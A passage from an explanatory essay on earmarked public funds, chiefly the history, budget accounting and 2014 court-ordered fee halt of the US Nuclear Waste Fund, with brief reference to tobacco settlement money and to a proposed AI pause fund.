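# Earmarked funds left unspent or diverted: the US Nuclear Waste Fund, tobacco settlement money, and what they imply for an AI pause fund

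## How money is earmarked and how an earmark fails

An earmarked fund, sometimes called a ring-fenced fund, is money that a law, a contract or a constitution reserves for a stated purpose. Governments use such funds for roads, pensions, hospital care and the cleanup of polluted land. Some work much as intended. In others, the money accumulates unspent or goes to things that have little to do with the original purpose. The two best-known American examples are the Nuclear Waste Fund and the tobacco settlement money.

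The Nuclear Waste Fund is a US Treasury account that holds fees from the owners of nuclear power plants. Congress created it through the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 to pay for a repository, a permanent underground store for spent reactor fuel. The fund held about $51.4 billion at the end of September 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*, and the United States still has no repository. Yucca Mountain in Nevada is the only candidate site that the law authorizes (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the Obama administration suspended work there, and Congress turned down the first Trump administration's requests for money to revive it. Congress released only $12.04 million for 2026, or about two cents for every hundred dollars in the fund, according to *Nuclear Waste Disposal*, the Department of Energy's budget request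 for fiscal year 2027. That money pays for work such as guarding the Yucca Mountain site and managing the fund's investments.

The tobacco money comes from a contract, the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, under which cigarette makers pay 46 states every year, with no end date, to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers. Many health advocates expected the states to spend much of the money on preventing smoking and helping smokers quit. The agreement doesn't require this, and the states have spent little of the money that way.

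An AI pause fund is money reserved for safety research, evaluation or institution-building while developers halt or slow the training of the most advanced AI systems. It would depend on somebody keeping the money for that purpose and releasing it when it was needed, which the Nuclear Waste Fund and the tobacco settlement both failed to ensure.

### Four separate acts

Any earmarked fund involves four steps, and different people may control each one. Someone collects the money through a tax, a fee or a legal settlement. Someone holds it in an account with its own records. A legislature authorizes the spending. An agency then spends the money by signing contracts, hiring people and paying bills. A law can guarantee one of these steps without guaranteeing the others.

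In the US federal government, the third act is an appropriation, a vote of Congress that permits an agency to spend up to a certain sum on certain things. An "authorization" is a law that sets up a programme and lists what it may pay for, but it need not release any money. David Bearden, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explained in testimony to Congress (*Nuclear Waste Fund*, 2015) that the Nuclear Waste Policy Act provides for the fee, creates a separate account to hold it and lists the permitted uses, but does not let the Department of Energy spend the money until Congress appropriates it in a later law. The fourth act has a separate condition, because construction of a repository cannot begin until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves a licence.

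Congress has also combined these pieces in other ways. *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000), Eric Patashnik's study of American trust funds, describes a tax without a fund. In 1980 Congress accepted President Carter's proposal to tax oil companies' windfall profits but refused to reserve the revenue for an Energy Security Trust Fund, even though 85 percent of respondents in a Harris survey favoured the idea. The 1994 crime law set up a Violent Crime Reduction Trust Fund with no dedicated revenue, so budget officials declined to class it as a trust fund. The Judgment Fund, which pays court judgments and settlements against the United States, has a standing appropriation with no fixed limit, so no one has to set money aside in advance or vote on it again.

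Spending is discretionary if Congress must vote on it afresh, usually every year and often under a cap, and mandatory if it flows from standing law. Opponents of a mandatory programme have to pass a new law to stop it, whereas opponents of a discretionary one only have to block a vote that its supporters must win every year. Spending from the Nuclear Waste Fund is discretionary, and a large balance does not exempt it from the cap. Money for the repository therefore competes with money for other programmes, however much the power companies have already paid in. Bearden points out that Congress applies the same limits to the Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund and the Superfund, which pays for cleaning up hazardous waste sites.

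### Trust funds, special funds and the general fund

The names of federal accounts suggest more protection than the law provides. The White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026), a chapter of the President's budget, gives the current definitions. The general fund receives all money that no law dedicates to another purpose, including virtually all income taxes, and pays for the general purposes of government. A special fund receives money that a law dedicates to a particular programme. The Treasury records that money separately, but Congress must still appropriate it before an agency can commit it. A trust fund also receives dedicated money, and differs from a special fund in that the law calls it a trust fund.

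The White House admits that the choice of label is often "arbitrary". One life insurance fund for veterans is a trust fund, for example, and another is not. Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), had reached the same conclusion in *Federal Trust and Other Earmarked Funds* (2001). The report contrasts the Superfund, which Congress designated as a trust fund, with the Nuclear Waste Fund, which has similar purposes but which the Treasury treats as a special fund. GAO did find that Congress uses the two types differently. Trust funds tend to be larger, and their money mostly serves long-term commitments such as Social Security. GAO classified no special fund at the time as serving a long-term commitment, including the Nuclear Waste Fund, even though nuclear waste disposal takes many decades.

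Most of these accounts hold Treasury securities. If a power company pays a $100 fee, the cash goes into the general fund, and the Treasury credits the Nuclear Waste Fund with $100, which it invests in a federal security, a promise to repay with interest. The government then spends the cash on whatever bills are due. When Congress appropriates the $100 for a repository years later, the Treasury redeems the security, and the government must find the cash by raising taxes, cutting other spending or borrowing (or, in a year of surplus, by paying off less old debt). GAO says "the balances are not cash". They are claims by one part of the government on another, so the claim and the debt cancel out in the accounts of the government as a whole.

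The Treasury pays interest in the same way, by crediting the fund with more securities. Department of Energy figures show that the Nuclear Waste Fund's income from 1983 to 2025 totaled $62.9 billion. Power companies paid $21.8 billion of this in fees, while $37.3 billion came from interest, investment gains and other revenues. More than half of the fund's income is therefore largely money that the government has promised to itself.

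The fund's balance is a real claim on the government. The full faith and credit of the United States backs its securities, as it backs privately held bonds, and Bearden calls the government's liability to the fund a financial commitment. But the government has committed to supply the money only once Congress has voted for it, and no one has set aside the cash, engineers or concrete.

In a private trust, the creator hands assets to a trustee, who has a legal (fiduciary) duty to manage them for the beneficiaries on the creator's terms. The beneficiaries can go to court if the trustee breaks those terms. According to GAO, the federal government owes no such duty to the beneficiaries of its trust funds, and it can change a fund's income, spending and purpose by changing the law. An older GAO report, *Trust Funds and the Federal Budget*, adds that the government mixes trust fund money with its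 other money and separates the two only in its records.

The government holds some money on terms closer to those of a private trust, including certain funds that belong to Indian tribes and the retirement savings of federal employees in the Thrift Savings Fund. Budget officials leave these funds out of the federal budget because the money belongs to someone else. Officials counted the tribal funds in the budget totals for three decades, then decided that they were trusts in the ordinary sense and removed them starting in fiscal year 2000. Congress did not choose this kind of arrangement for the Nuclear Waste Fund.

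### Unspent, diverted or supplanted

An earmark can fail in several ways, and a coastal state with an invented flood barrier is enough to tell them apart.

The simplest failure is money left unspent, as when the state collects $100 million for the barrier and twenty years later still has the money but has not built the barrier. A large balance does not prove that an earmark has failed in this way. Only 53 of the 392 earmarked funds that GAO counted in fiscal year 1999 had balances below $500,000, and a pension fund is supposed to build up money long before it pays out. A balance becomes a failure when the work is overdue. For nuclear waste, the deadline was 31 January 1998, the date by which the government had promised to begin taking spent fuel.

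Diversion is the use of earmarked or expected money for another purpose, as when the state collects $100 million for the barrier and spends $70 million of it on prisons. Diversion can be legal. Congress has directed the interest on a fund for restoring abandoned mines to a benefits fund for retired miners, which some would call a sensible use and others a raid. Ordinary Treasury borrowing from a fund is harder to classify. The cash pays for other things, but the Treasury still owes the fund the money, so this is a loan unless Congress later cancels the debt or changes the fund's purpose. Critics have long complained that trust fund surpluses make the rest of the budget look healthier than it is. According to White House figures for 2025, trust funds ran a surplus of $96.3 billion, which reduced the government's overall deficit from $1,871 billion to about $1,775 billion.

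Supplantation is the hardest failure to detect. If the state already spends $40 million a year on flood defences, it can raise $40 million a year from a new flood fee, withdraw its old $40 million, and still spend only $40 million. Every dollar of the fee has gone to flood defences, so an auditor who checks only the fee account will find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor would have to know what the state would have spent without the fee. Patashnik's *Putting Trust in the US Budget* describes a long, related dispute over the Aviation Trust Fund. Presidents and budget officials have wanted the fund to cover much of the running cost of air traffic control, while aviation lobbyists and their allies in Congress have insisted that general taxes should pay most of it and leave the fund for investment. Both sides could claim to respect the earmark because they disagreed about its purpose,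 and such disputes are very hard to settle when the purpose is loosely worded.

### Why legislatures earmark, and why the promise is weak

Earmarking is popular with legislators. Members of Congress introduced more than 580 bills to create or change federal trust funds in the eighteen months to July 2010, according to *Federal Trust Funds and the Budget* (Hungerford 2010). The usual explanation treats an earmark as a promise. The current majority tells people where the money from a new fee or tax will go so that they will accept it, and assures beneficiaries that the money will be there so that they will plan around the programme. It also wants to hold later majorities to both promises, since it will not be in office to keep them.

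Brookings' *Political Myopia and Policy Commitment Devices* (2016) groups earmarking with other devices against short-term thinking, and quotes a description of a constitution as a limit imposed "by Peter when sober on Peter when drunk". An ordinary law is a weaker restraint than a constitution because the legislature it binds can repeal it. Making the spending mandatory makes repeal harder but not impossible. GAO's *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds* notes that neither trust fund status nor a legal entitlement to payment stops Congress and the President from changing the law.

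Patashnik argues that earmarks still have some value. He sees budgeting as a form of contracting, in which politicians make pledges of varying credibility, and he finds that a trust fund does add some credibility. Its defenders can claim a moral right to the money because people have paid in, and this argument has often shielded programmes from normal budget control. But his concluding chapter says that trust funds have never set aside the economic resources to pay for long-term commitments, even though they have pushed politicians into honouring them. He concludes that such devices work best when they fit the incentives that officeholders already have.

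Social Security fits that conclusion well. It sends money to millions of voters every month, and a legislator who cut it would hear from them at once. A nuclear repository is close to the opposite case, because much of its benefit goes to people not yet born and legislators rarely lose their seats over another year's delay. Patashnik has no chapter on nuclear waste. His cases are Social Security, Medicare, highways, airports and the Superfund, along with two proposals that failed. The Superfund is the closest to nuclear waste. According to his *Putting Trust in the US Budget*, its designers at the Environmental Protection Agency believed that voters would become less committed to the cleanup if they saw its true cost. The designers therefore looked for money outside general taxation, chiefly from the chemical and petroleum industries, to protect the programme from competition in the budget.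 The protection was only partial, since the Superfund still needs appropriations under the annual limits.

There are also reasonable arguments against making earmarks stronger. GAO warns that interest groups may press to spend dedicated money simply because it is available. A purpose that seemed urgent to one legislature may seem foolish thirty years later, and later voters have a fair claim to decide for themselves. But if legislatures are free to drop bad commitments, they can also neglect good ones, and under annual appropriations they can do so without making a public decision.

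In *Statutory Contracts*, Gordon argues that appropriations law cannot remove the risk that a later Congress or President will cut off a long programme. Gordon proposes that Congress promise to pay outside parties for specified work, which would give those parties a legal claim and a reason to defend the programme. The nuclear waste programme already had contracts, but in these the power companies paid and the government promised to take their fuel. When the government failed to take it, the companies sued for the cost of storing it themselves. By the end of fiscal year 2015, according to Bearden, they had received $5.3 billion, all from the Judgment Fund rather than the account that held their fees.

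## The Nuclear Waste Fund from 1982 to 2010

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran nuclear policy, tried to develop repositories in Kansas and New Mexico for the country's most radioactive waste. Local and state opposition stopped both, according to GAO's *Commercial Nuclear Waste* (2011). With the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which President Reagan signed in January 1983, Congress tried to settle who would dispose of the waste, by when, and at whose expense.

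### The bargain of 1982

The Act made the government responsible for disposing of spent fuel and required the utilities to pay for it. From 7 April 1983 each utility owed one mil, or a tenth of a cent, for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity it sold. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that ran 90 percent of the time would owe about $7.9 million a year. State regulators let the utilities pass the fee on to customers, so a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear power in a year paid $10 towards a repository.

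Utilities also owed a one-time fee for the fuel they had used before that date. They could pay in instalments over ten years, pay a lump sum with interest at any time before the government took their first fuel, or pay early without interest. Many paid early. The Office of Civilian Radioactive Waste Management (OCRWM), which the Act created inside the Department of Energy, received about $1.4 billion in one-time fees in fiscal year 1985 alone, according to its *Monthly Summary of Program Financial and Budget Information* for the end of 2004. Others still owed about $3 billion decades later.

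In return for the fees, the department signed a Standard Contract with each utility and promised to begin taking its spent fuel by 31 January 1998. Most federal contracts make the government's performance "subject to appropriations", but the Standard Contract did not, as Hezir (2011) points out in *Budget and Financial Management Improvements to the Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF)*. The government's duty depended only on the utilities paying their fees. Congress had therefore let the department take on this duty while still deciding each year whether to fund it.

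But Senator James McClure, a sponsor of the Act who managed it in the Senate, said that the fund would provide "an assured source of funds" and end yearly upsets in the budget. Representative Morris Udall, another sponsor, told the House that the repository would not burden the federal budget. Several provisions reflected these hopes. The department was to submit a budget every three years instead of every year, and the White House budget office could not control the timing of its spending within the year. When the fund ran short, the department could also borrow from the Treasury with Congress's approval. It borrowed $254 million in 1983, before much fee income had arrived, and repaid the loan in 1985.

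An earlier Senate bill went further, proposing a fund for temporary storage that would sit outside the federal budget and need no appropriations. The final Act was a compromise that kept appropriations, in the hope that they would cover long periods. In October 1981, Thomas Cotton of the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on science, had warned a House subcommittee that a predictable income was not enough if Congress could put off the spending whenever the budget was tight. He thought that balancing steady progress against democratic oversight might be among the hardest parts of designing the programme, and he did not claim that simply removing Congress's control was the answer.

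The three-year budgets never came about. OCRWM requested money each year, like the department's other programmes, and according to Hezir neither the White House budget office nor the appropriations committees told it to do otherwise.

### From nine sites to one

The Act called for a search across several states and, eventually, two repositories. Many people expected one in the West and one in the East. In February 1983 the department identified nine possible sites for the first repository, six in the West and three in the South. By May 1986 it had narrowed them to three: Hanford in Washington state, Deaf Smith County in Texas, and Yucca Mountain in Nevada, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. Each lay in a different kind of rock, and the department planned to study all three in detail before choosing one.

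The search for a second site ended sooner. In January 1986 the department published a draft list of twelve areas in seven states, and four months later it postponed the work indefinitely.

In December 1987 Congress amended the Act, cancelled the second repository and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The department had not finished comparing that site with the other two candidates, in Washington and Texas. Congress made the change in a budget reconciliation act, a large bill that adjusts taxes and spending to meet fiscal targets. The cost of studying three sites may have been one reason. OCRWM's accounts show that it spent about $243 million on the Washington and Texas projects in fiscal year 1987, more than twice what it spent on Yucca Mountain.

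Work in Nevada then went slowly. The department did not start new surface tests until July 1991, and its tunnel-boring machine started trial runs in September 1994. The machine came out of the far side of the mountain in 1997. In December 1996 the department had told the utilities that it would miss the 1998 deadline. Its "viability assessment", published in December 1998, almost a year after that deadline, found no reason to give up on the site.

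The Secretary of Energy and President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain in February 2002. Nevada's governor issued a notice of disapproval in April, but Congress overrode him and formally approved the site with a resolution that Bush signed in July. The Department of Energy still needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it submitted an 8,600-page application in June 2008. It first hoped to open the repository in 2017, and later in 2020.

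Even a finished repository would have been too small, because the Act limited it to 70,000 metric tons of waste. Cawley (2007) told Congress in *The Federal Government's Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act* that about 65,000 tons of existing waste were already destined for the site and that reactors were adding 2,000 tons a year.

The project ended before the Commission could rule on the licence. In March 2009 President Obama's Secretary of Energy announced plans to end it, and in February 2010 the President's budget proposed no money for it. On 3 March 2010 the department moved to withdraw its application "with prejudice", which would have ruled out the site for good. The Commission's licensing board refused on 29 June, because it read the Act as requiring the department to continue. The department closed the programme anyway by 30 September. It cut about 180 federal jobs, ended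 its contractors' work and sent office furniture to other sites.

### Why a large balance did not buy a repository

When the Department of Energy gave up on Yucca Mountain, the Nuclear Waste Fund held about $25 billion. The money was hard to use because of how budget officials classified the fees and the spending.

The federal government recorded each fee as an offsetting receipt, a payment to the government that counts as negative spending and so lowers the deficit in the year it arrives. It put these receipts on the mandatory side of the budget because Congress had set the original fee in permanent law. The Department of Energy assessed whether the fee was adequate using the programme's costs over more than a century, so the fee did not rise or fall with any one year's appropriation.

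Spending on the repository counted as discretionary and the utilities' fees did not, so the fees did not make room in the budget for more work on it. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets much of its fee income according to what Congress appropriates for it, and budget officials subtract those fees directly from its appropriation. Fees covered about 90 percent of the Commission's budget this way in 2011.

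The separation mattered more as Congress tried to control the deficit. Hezir traces the change through several budget laws:

- The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, exposed the fund's spending to automatic cuts across the budget if Congress missed its deficit targets.
- Amendments in 1987 put the spending under a cap that covered all domestic discretionary programmes. The White House budget office had until then given the waste programme its own planning target. It now made the programme compete with the rest of the Department of Energy.
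- The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 set new caps, and negotiators in Congress expressly placed the waste programme under them. The Act also introduced "pay-as-you-go", a rule that any law raising mandatory spending must come with savings or revenue elsewhere.

Congress could have moved repository spending to the mandatory side of the budget, where the fees were, but budget officials would have counted that as new mandatory spending. Under the pay-as-you-go rule, supporters would then have had to find an equal saving elsewhere, even though the utilities had already paid the fees.

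Hezir also says the 1985 law put the fund "on budget", though by his own account the 1982 compromise had already done so. The statutory caps lapsed after 2002 and did not return until 2011. In between, Congress still worked within yearly budget resolutions, and its appropriations committees divided the total among subcommittees, so the repository still had to compete for funding.

### A worked example

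Suppose that in one year utilities pay $750 million in fees, and Congress appropriates $200 million for the repository, all of which the department spends that year. The government takes in $550 million more than it spends on waste, so its deficit is that much lower than it would otherwise have been, and the fund's balance rises by the same amount. These sums are close to the real ones reported by OCRWM, which show fees running at about $750 million a year when Congress appropriated $189 million from the fund for fiscal year 2008.

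After ten such years, the fund holds $5.5 billion, excluding interest, and deficits over that period have been a total of $5.5 billion lower. In the eleventh year, the department has its licence and asks for $2 billion to start building.

Budget officials count the whole $2 billion as new discretionary spending. They can't subtract the $5.5 billion, because they already subtracted it in the years when the fees arrived, and doing so again would make the government's borrowing look smaller than it was. They don't subtract the eleventh year's $750 million from the appropriation either, because that money still counts on the mandatory side.

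The appropriations subcommittee that funds energy and water projects must therefore find $1.8 billion more for the repository than the year before. With a hypothetical fixed budget of $30 billion, it has to take that money from laboratories, dams and other projects, most of which have supporters in Congress. A member can vote against the repository without reducing federal revenue, since the utilities will pay their $750 million either way.

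The accounting rule is reasonable, because the government does have to raise or borrow $2 billion in the eleventh year, and a budget that hid this would be misleading. But the Congresses that collect the fees get a lower deficit for each year they delay spending them, and a later Congress has to find the cash.

### The totals from 1983 to 2015

The actual figures followed the same pattern for three decades. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, added them up in testimony by its analyst Kim Cawley. Cawley (2015), in *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act*, gave these totals for 1983 to 2015, in the dollars of each year:

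| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Fees from utilities | 21.6 |
| Interest credited to the fund | 20.3 |
| Spending from the fund | 7.6 |
| Balance at the end of fiscal year 2015 | 34.3 |
| Net reduction in federal deficits (fees minus spending) | 14.0 |

The $14 billion does not include interest, because the Treasury's interest payments only moved money from one government account to another. But the interest, $1.4 billion in 2015, raised the amount that Congress could appropriate for waste disposal under the Act, so the fund kept growing after the fees stopped in 2014.

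The department had counted on that interest from early on. In 2001 it expected fees to cover 44 percent of the repository's lifetime cost and interest on unspent fees to cover 27 percent, according to Cawley's 2007 testimony. Taxpayers would pay the remaining 29 percent directly, the share for waste from nuclear weapons production. The interest fairly compensated the utilities and their customers for the government's use of their money.

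The waste programme as a whole reduced deficits by less than the $14 billion, because the government also spent $9 billion from general funds on weapons waste and on damages to utilities for the missed deadline. The net reduction was about $5 billion, and Cawley expected further damages to use up roughly that amount within ten years.

Representative Rick Boucher, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the programme, told a hearing in 2008 that most of the fund's money had in practice "been expended for other purposes" (FYI: Science Policy News, *Funding Mechanism Vital to Yucca Mountain Construction*, 2008). He was right that the cash had been spent, but the Treasury still owed the fund the money.

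### Attempts to reconnect the fees and the spending

People inside and outside government recognized this problem early and proposed many ways around it. In 1984 an advisory panel that the Act had called for recommended a government corporation with its own fund, free of the normal budget limits. President Clinton's budget for 1995 proposed letting the department spend half of each year's fees without an appropriation, and his next budget proposed making all the spending mandatory. Both times he offered savings elsewhere to satisfy pay-as-you-go.

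In 1997 the House and the Senate each passed a bill that would have tied part or all of the fee to the amount Congress appropriated. To cover the budgetary cost, each bill required utilities to pay their overdue one-time fees by a fixed date. A House committee approved a bill in 1999 to take the fund off the budget, and another in 2004 to let the fees offset the appropriations, as the Bush administration had proposed earlier that year. None of these proposals changed how the fund worked.

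Joseph Hezir made the most detailed case for reform in a 2011 paper for the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, which the Obama administration had set up to find an alternative to Yucca Mountain. He had worked at the White House budget office for eighteen years and had run its energy and science division from 1986 to 1992, when Congress tightened the caps.

Hezir proposed that utilities continue to owe one mil per kilowatt-hour but pay only as much each year as Congress appropriated. They would hold the rest in reserve accounts and owe interest on it. The government could then reclassify the fees as offsetting collections, which count directly against the spending they pay for.

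In the worked example, utilities would pay the Treasury $200 million and keep $550 million in reserve in each of the first ten years, and the net appropriation would be zero. When the department asked for $2 billion, the utilities would pay that year's $750 million plus $1.25 billion from their reserves, and the net appropriation would again be zero. Even without interest, ten years of reserves could support construction at that pace for a little over four years. Funding the repository would no longer require taking money from dams and laboratories.

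Hezir had precedents for reclassification. Budget officials had reclassified the fees of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in the 1996 budget and some receipts from federal power sales in the 2001 and 2010 budgets. A 2004 survey found that officials had reclassified 33 accounts across the government in nine years without new legislation. Hezir also argued that the department already had legal authority to keep such income if an appropriations act permitted it.

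But White House budget staff had told the department in 2004 that reclassifying the waste fee would require a new law, because Congress had set the fee by statute. They also needed the agreement of CBO and the congressional budget committees, and doubted they would get it. The plan would have raised the deficit immediately, by $550 million a year in the example, because the Treasury would no longer receive the surplus fees. It also would not have released the $24 billion already in the fund. To release that money, Hezir suggested turning the account into a revolving fund, which can spend its income without an appropriation. That change did require legislation, and pay-as-you-go rules would have applied to the spending it allowed.

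The utilities also had to agree, because the plan changed their contracts. Energy Secretary Federico Peña had made them a similar offer in 1998, under which they could keep the surplus fees and invest them at market rates if they gave up their claims over the missed deadline. They all refused, to keep those claims.

Hezir acknowledged that zero net cost would not guarantee that Congress appropriated the money. It would only remove one reason to refuse.

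### Did the budget rules or Nevada stop the repository?

The simplest explanation for the failure is that the budget rules left the programme short of money. According to GAO, yearly appropriations averaged about $90 million less than the department requested. The department asked for $591 million in both 2003 and 2004, and received $457 million and then $577 million. In 2008 it received $108 million less than it requested, FYI: Science Policy News reported.

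These gaps probably understate how far funding fell short of what the work needed, because the White House budget office trimmed the department's plans to fit its own targets before Congress saw any request. Funding was also erratic. GAO says that appropriations varied by as much as 20 percent from year to year, but OCRWM's figures show that the programme's funding fell by 40 percent in 1996. The table below gives some of those figures in millions of dollars.

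| Fiscal year | Fees paid by utilities | Appropriated from the fund | Appropriated for weapons waste | Total for OCRWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 441 | 499 | 0 | 499 |
| 1991 | 600 | 243 | 0 | 243 |
| 1995 | 615 | 393 | 129 | 522 |
| 1996 | 634 | 151 | 163 | 314 |
| 2002 | 712 | 95 | 280 | 375 |
| 2004 | 732 | 189 | 388 | 577 |

In 1987 Congress appropriated more from the fund than utilities paid into it. By 2002 it was appropriating 13 cents for every dollar of fees. The timing seems to fit the budget-cap explanation, since the first cap on the programme's spending dates from 1987.

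But spending from the fund also fell for two other reasons. After Congress dropped the Washington and Texas sites, the department's spending on them fell from $243 million in 1987 to $18 million in 1989, while spending on Yucca Mountain rose from $103 million to $180 million. The total fell mainly because there was less to study. Then, from 1993, Congress began paying the taxpayers' share for weapons waste, which it had barely paid before. That money made up almost half of the programme's appropriations from 1993 to 2004, but only 29 percent of the total since 1983, which was close to the share the department thought taxpayers owed. Some of the decline in spending from the fund therefore came from the government making up for its earlier underpayment.

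The shortfalls were also small compared with the cost of construction. At $90 million a year, they would add up to about $2.3 billion over 25 years. GAO calculated that construction would have cost over $1.7 billion a year on average and more than $2 billion in some years, while the programme had been getting a few hundred million dollars a year. Edward Sproat, who ran OCRWM, told the House in 2008 that the repository could not be built or operated at this level of funding, and he called the funding mechanism "the key issue" for moving the project forward. He was probably right about the years ahead. But the department never received a licence to build, so the project ended before construction, when the budget rules would have done the most damage.

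Nevada's opposition is a better explanation for why the project ended. Congress had chosen the state to take the country's commercial spent fuel, though none of the 75 sites storing it in 2011 was in Nevada. The Act offered Nevada $20 million a year once the first fuel arrived, which officials told GAO was too little to be an incentive. No agreement gave Nevada a formal role in overseeing the project. When the department found that water moved through the mountain faster than it had thought, it added titanium drip shields and changed the waste canisters without consulting the state, according to a former department official and local representatives. Those changes later became a focus of the challenges to the licence.

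The Department of Energy did open a different repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, without a fund of utility fees. The plant takes long-lived waste from weapons production. New Mexico resisted that project too, and sued. The department responded by paying for an independent group of technical experts from 1978 and signing an agreement in 1981 that gave the state more say. It later guaranteed $300 million for the state's highways. The comparison is imperfect, because the nearby town of Carlsbad supported the plant and the plant does not take spent fuel from power stations. New Mexico never agreed to accept the more radioactive waste. Still, the comparison suggests that a dedicated fund was neither enough to get a repository built nor strictly necessary.

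The events of 2010 also point to politics rather than a shortage of money. The department told GAO that it had no technical or safety objection to Yucca Mountain. It ended the project because, it said, the site was "not a workable option", citing the lack of public acceptance in Nevada. The department used the programme's remaining money for that year to shut the project down. A technical review that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished in 2015 also suggests that safety was not the deciding issue. It found that the design met the safety requirements for the period after the repository closed, according to a House committee memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). However, some 300 legal and technical challenges to the application remained unresolved.

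Neither explanation covers the late safety standards or the turnover in leadership, and better funding would not have fixed either problem. The Environmental Protection Agency did not issue safety standards for Yucca Mountain until 2001, fourteen years after Congress picked the site, and it revised them in 2008 to cover a million years instead of ten thousand. OCRWM had 17 directors between 1983 and 2010, more than half of them only acting.

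The two main explanations also overlap. Because the money needed a new vote every year, opponents of Yucca Mountain could stop the project without repealing the law that named it. The 1982 Act still required the department to pursue a licence, and the licensing board said so, but Congress ended the department's work on the application through a stopgap spending law for 2011. Hezir concludes that the appropriations process, from which the Act was meant to shield the programme, became the main way to change nuclear waste policy.

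Permanent funding would have made that harder, but it would not have forced an unwilling administration to build. The department would still have needed permits from Nevada and a law setting aside the land. Choosing a single site in 1987 did more lasting harm, because it left the country with no other candidate when an administration turned against Yucca Mountain. Some officials told GAO that starting again could delay a repository by at least twenty years. The department closed the project in September 2010 but kept collecting the fee, about $750 million a year.

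## The court order that ended the nuclear fee in 2014, and the balance since

State regulators and utilities could not make Congress spend the money in the Nuclear Waste Fund, but they could challenge the fee because the 1982 Act requires the Secretary of Energy to determine every year whether the fee is adequate. If the expected income is too small or too large for the cost of disposal, the Secretary must propose a change to Congress. While the Department of Energy was pursuing Yucca Mountain, it could compare the projected cost of that repository with projected fees and interest, but after 2010 it was charging for a repository that had no site, design or opening date.

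The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents the state officials who oversee electricity prices, sued the Department in 2011. Nuclear plant operators brought a second case, and the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard the two together. The regulators had a direct interest because utilities passed the fee on to their customers.

### The first ruling, in 2012

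The Department argued that the Secretary did not have to examine the fee unless someone brought him evidence that it was too high or too low. On 1 June 2012 the court rejected this argument. It ruled that the Secretary had to look into the facts himself and reach a conclusion, and that he had not reached one.

The judges also found fault with the Department's reasoning. The Department had stopped producing detailed cost analyses without explaining why. It had failed to exclude costs it had already paid and the cost of disposing of weapons waste, which the utilities do not owe. It had used the cost of Yucca Mountain, which it had abandoned, as a stand-in for the cost of whatever replaced it. It had also ignored the interest on the fund, about $1.3 billion a year, which was well above the $750 million a year that utilities were paying in fees. Counting that interest could have changed the result,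 because the right fee was zero if the balance and its interest were enough to pay for disposal.

The court left the fee in place for the time being. It gave the Secretary six months to produce a new assessment and kept control of the case so it could deal quickly with any further challenge.

### A range of almost $7 trillion

The Department corrected the accounting faults in its new assessment but still did not say whether the fee was adequate. It estimated that, after paying for disposal, the fund could have anything from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus. It said this range was too wide for the Secretary to tell whether the fee was too high or too low.

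On 19 November the court ruled against the Department again. In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, Judge Silberman (2013) called the range "absolutely useless" for judging the fee. He wrote that the Secretary had a duty to reach a conclusion and could not satisfy it by concluding that no conclusion was possible.

Very long forecasts easily produce ranges as wide as this one. With no withdrawals, a balance of $27 billion, roughly what the fund held in early 2012, would grow over a century to about $196 billion at 2 percent a year and about $3.6 trillion at 5 percent. The Department therefore had some reason to be unsure, but it was charging the utilities $750 million a year and could not say whether they needed to pay any of it.

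The Department based its position on a waste strategy that it had published in January 2013. Silberman found that the strategy conflicted with the law on almost every important point:

| | The Department's strategy | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Site of the repository | Somewhere other than Yucca Mountain | Yucca Mountain only |
| Temporary storage | Could open by 2025, before a repository had a construction licence | Only after a repository has a construction licence |
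| Consent of the host state | Required | Congress may override a state's objection |
| Completion of the repository | 2048 | 1998 |

The Department replied that some of its earlier assessments had also assumed changes in the law. Silberman saw a difference between expecting Congress to fill small gaps and expecting it to reverse the whole scheme.

The Department also complained that it had been left with no site whose costs it could use. The court had told it in 2012 not to use Yucca Mountain's costs, and the utilities now said that it could not assume any other site. Silberman answered that the Department had created this problem itself, because it could have used Yucca Mountain's costs if it were still pursuing the site.

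### What the court ordered

The Department asked to redo the assessment. The court refused because it had no confidence that a third attempt would be better.

The government also argued that stopping the fee could shift the cost of disposal to future customers. Silberman accepted that this might happen but said that any change to the fee moves costs between generations. The government's argument still has some force, since customers who use nuclear power while the fee is zero don't pay into the fund for disposing of the resulting waste.

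The other argument was that the utilities were already winning damages for the government's failure to take their fuel. Silberman treated that failure as a separate wrong. His ruling gave the utilities no compensation, and they would still eventually have to pay to dispose of their waste.

The court ordered the Secretary to send Congress a proposal to set the fee to zero. The fee would stay at zero until the Secretary chose to comply with the Act as written or Congress enacted a different plan for the waste. The fee fell to zero on 16 May 2014.

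If Yucca Mountain were revived or Congress passed a new law, the Secretary could carry out a proper assessment. Utilities would resume payments only if that assessment found that the fund needed more money. Had the payments continued at the old rate, utilities would have paid about $9 billion more by May 2026.

The halt also removed an incentive for Congress to leave the fees unspent, since doing so had lowered the deficit by about $750 million a year. Spending on a repository would still add to the deficit.

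Three months earlier, on 13 August 2013, the same appeals court had ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its review of the Yucca Mountain licence, in a suit brought by Washington state, South Carolina and several private parties. The Commission finished its technical review, but the Department did nothing to restart the rest of the licensing process and Congress did not fund it, according to a House committee memo reproduced by Hill Heat. The court could enforce the statutes that required officials to review the licence and justify the fee, but it could not make Congress provide the money.

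### Income without fees

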